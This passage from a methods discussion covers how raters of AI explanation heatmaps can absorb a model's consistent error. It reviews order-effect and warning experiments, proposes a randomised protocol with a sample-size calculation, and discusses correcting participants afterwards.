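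Unexposed raters can still be wrong, because they may share a misconception from medical school or reject a heatmap that shows something new. Doctors at a hospital that decided against the heatmaps may also differ from those at a hospital that bought them, perhaps by being more sceptical of AI. If a hospital introduces heatmaps one department at a time, in random order, doctors in the departments still waiting can serve as comparable raters.

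### The order in which people see things

When people judge several things in a row, what they see first can affect how they judge the rest. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people for their opinions of four products. Participants gave an opinion after reading the product description, after reading either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and after reading the other. The summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

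The same problem could arise when researchers compare two explanation methods, although a product summary is not an explanation of a model. If everyone saw the heatmaps from method A first, they might judge method B by what they had learned from A. Randomising the order stops this from always favouring the same method.

Varying the order in which participants see two methods doesn't stop them from learning from the first, and averaging over both orders removes the bias only if each method affects judgements of the other equally. This seems unlikely if one method makes a consistent error and the other makes scattered ones, because people can learn a false rule only from the consistent error. In that case, researchers can limit the comparison to the ratings each participant gave to the first method they saw. They lose half of their data, but the remaining ratings are free of the other method's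 influence.

### Warnings

A warning is meant to stop people from learning the AI's error at all. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people, using the invented tissue samples from their earlier work. Participants classified 60 samples and then another 25. Most had the AI's advice, without explanations, for the first 60 and worked alone on the last 25. Ten of the first 60 samples had one particular mix of dark and light cells, and the AI was wrong about all ten.

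In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

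| Experiment | Information about errors | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Among people who had used the AI, those who read about its errors always did better than those who read nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate helps more than stating the accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. The "20% wrong" group did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group at any point. It made significantly fewer errors than the group with no information, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The three groups did not differ significantly once they worked without the AI.

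The second experiment provides the best evidence that a warning helps, since people who had read it made significantly fewer errors over the whole session. In the third experiment, the warning hardly helped while people were using the AI. Those who had read it misclassified 32% of the affected samples, eight times the rate of people who never had the AI. When everyone then worked without the AI, people who had read the warning no longer made significantly more errors than those who never had the AI, while people who had not read it still did. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly, so this experiment only suggests that the warning reduced carry-over.

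The warning also did not clearly stop people from applying the AI's error to new cases. In the second experiment, participants classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. People who had read the warning gave answers consistent with the AI's earlier error 59% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had not read it, a difference that could be due to chance.

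A warning can also make people trust a good system less. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias had this effect on trust in a fair model, although in the first experiment the information about errors did not affect how people classified the other samples. Warnings therefore seem better suited to everyday use than to a test of explanations, where they might make raters stricter about both correct and incorrect explanations.

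The doctor would also need a warning that an explanation can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right, and none of these experiments tested that warning. The model in the example predicts the disease well, so a message that the AI can be wrong gives the doctor no particular reason to doubt the heatmap.

### Tests without the AI

Testing people alone before and after they see explanations shows whether their judgement has changed, but doesn't protect it. Having people practise the task by themselves first doesn't protect it either. In the earlier experiments by Vicente and Matute, people who had done so followed the AI's error as often as everyone else.

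The two tests have to be equally difficult. *Don't be Fooled* drew the buildings for each stage from separate pools and showed everyone the same number in each style. Chiaburu and colleagues gave each person five easy and five hard pictures of bees in every round, judging difficulty by how confident the model was. Studies also need a group that never sees the AI, because people can improve with practice or get worse as they tire.

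The tests must also include cases in which the learned error leads to a wrong answer, and researchers should score these separately. In the third warning experiment, when people worked alone at the end, those who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the affected samples, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. Across all samples that had a right answer, the error rates were 9% and 6%, so anyone who looked only at the overall score could easily have missed that the error had carried over.

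### A full protocol

Researchers could combine these protections in one experiment:

1. They build a task with a known right answer, along with correct explanations and incorrect ones that all repeat the same false rule, such as that age is a sign of the disease.
2. All participants say which features they think matter and solve some cases alone.
3. The researchers divide them at random into three groups. Everyone sees the same cases with the same correct advice, but one group also sees correct explanations, another sees incorrect ones, and the third sees none.
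4. Everyone solves new cases alone, including some for which the false rule gives the wrong answer.
5. Everyone rates the same new explanations, half of them correct and half incorrect, in random order and without knowing which are which.
6. The researchers tell everyone what was false and check that they have understood.

The group that saw no explanations serves as the unexposed raters. Participants were assigned at random, so this group should not differ systematically from the others in any other way. Suppose two of the groups gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 (the numbers are invented).

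| Seen earlier | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect explanations | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

People who have not seen the error rate correct explanations 1.5 points higher than incorrect ones, but the gap is only 0.1 points among people who have seen it. In this protocol, carry-over is the 1.4-point reduction in the gap. Of that reduction, 1.1 points come from higher ratings for incorrect explanations and 0.3 from lower ratings for correct ones, perhaps because people now expect to see the red entry for age.

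The gap between ratings of correct and incorrect explanations is a better measure than the rating of incorrect explanations alone. People may become more lenient as they get used to a task, as some participants in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues may have done. If they rated everything a point higher, the gap would stay the same. If the gap also shrank in the group that saw correct explanations, the cause would probably be familiarity with explanations in general, not the false rule.

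A loss of this size would affect which explanations developers keep. Suppose they ask 20 people to rate correct and incorrect explanations, then keep whichever get the higher average rating. If the gap between the two ratings varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the developers would keep the incorrect explanations about 38% of the time when the raters had seen the error, and almost never when they hadn't.

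The questions in the second step could affect the result. Someone who has just said that age is irrelevant may try to stay consistent with that answer, as the radiologists seem to have done, and the experiment would then underestimate carry-over. Researchers can check for this by having a randomly chosen half of each group skip that step.

The protocol covers the second, third and fourth steps of the circularity argument. To include the fifth, researchers would have to show the winning explanations to new participants and repeat the process.

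### How many people it would take

The final test in *Don't be Fooled* offers a basis for estimating the size of the groups. The gap in accuracy between people who had seen correct and incorrect explanations was 9.17 percentage points, with 40 people in each group and a t value of 1.742. The t value is the gap divided by its standard error, so the spread of individual scores follows:

standard error = 9.17 / 1.742 = 5.26 points

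standard deviation = 5.26 / √(2/40) = 23.5 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, researchers would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23.5² / 9.17² ≈ 103

people in each group, or about 310 in all. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

This may be far too few people. The two groups' improvement since the first test differed by only 2.5 points. If that were the true effect and the spread were the same, each group would need nearly 1,400 people. However, a consistent error might have a larger effect than the varied errors in that study. The calculation also applies to accuracy, so researchers measuring carry-over in ratings would need a pilot study to find out how much ratings vary.

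A longer test would require fewer participants. With only six buildings, one lucky guess raises a person's score by 17 points. If the test had 24 equally difficult buildings, about 58 people per group would be enough to detect the 9.17-point gap.

Longer tests are tiring, and the full protocol uses more than the 30 pictures that may have tired participants in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues. Tiredness that affects all groups equally is more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one. Paying participants for correct answers may help, and those in *Don't be Fooled* earned four pence for each. Researchers could also hold the final test and the ratings on another day, which would show whether the carry-over lasts.

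Experts are the hardest participants to find. Rosbach and colleagues had 28. Fogliato and colleagues had 19, and estimated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. With the spread calculated above, a study with two groups of 14 could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more, so it could easily find no significant carry-over even if there was a good deal of it.

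Researchers could measure carry-over in laypeople with an invented task and save the few available experts as unexposed raters. The results would not transfer exactly to experts, because doctors who know a disease well may learn less from a false heatmap than people who have never heard of the disease.

### Correcting participants afterwards

Researchers who teach participants something false have a duty to correct it. The correction also matters for the fifth step, because a doctor who leaves the study believing that age is a sign of the disease may apply that belief to patients, enter it in records that train another model, or rely on it when rating explanations in another study.

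Agudo and colleagues told their participants the real purpose of the study at the end. This common practice may not undo the effects of repeated false explanations. *Don't be Fooled* cites research in which the effects of misinformation persisted after attempts to correct it, and the students in the firefighter experiment still found their own reasons convincing after a correction.

A correction should therefore address the reasons as well as the evidence. For the doctor, it could explain that the model used age only to adjust the blood pressure reading, and that older patients are no more likely to have the disease. The researchers could then repeat the questions they asked at the start of the experiment and go over any answers that still contain the error. They also need to give the correction to people who drop out early, since they may have seen dozens of false explanations.

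Vicente and Matute made up the disease, the tissue samples and the AI, partly for ethical reasons and partly so that participants' prior knowledge would not affect the results. A lasting false belief about an invented disease won't harm patients, although the habit of trusting heatmaps could still carry over to real diseases. Researchers who use a real disease should record which doctors saw the false explanations, because those doctors no longer count as unexposed raters, even after a successful correction.
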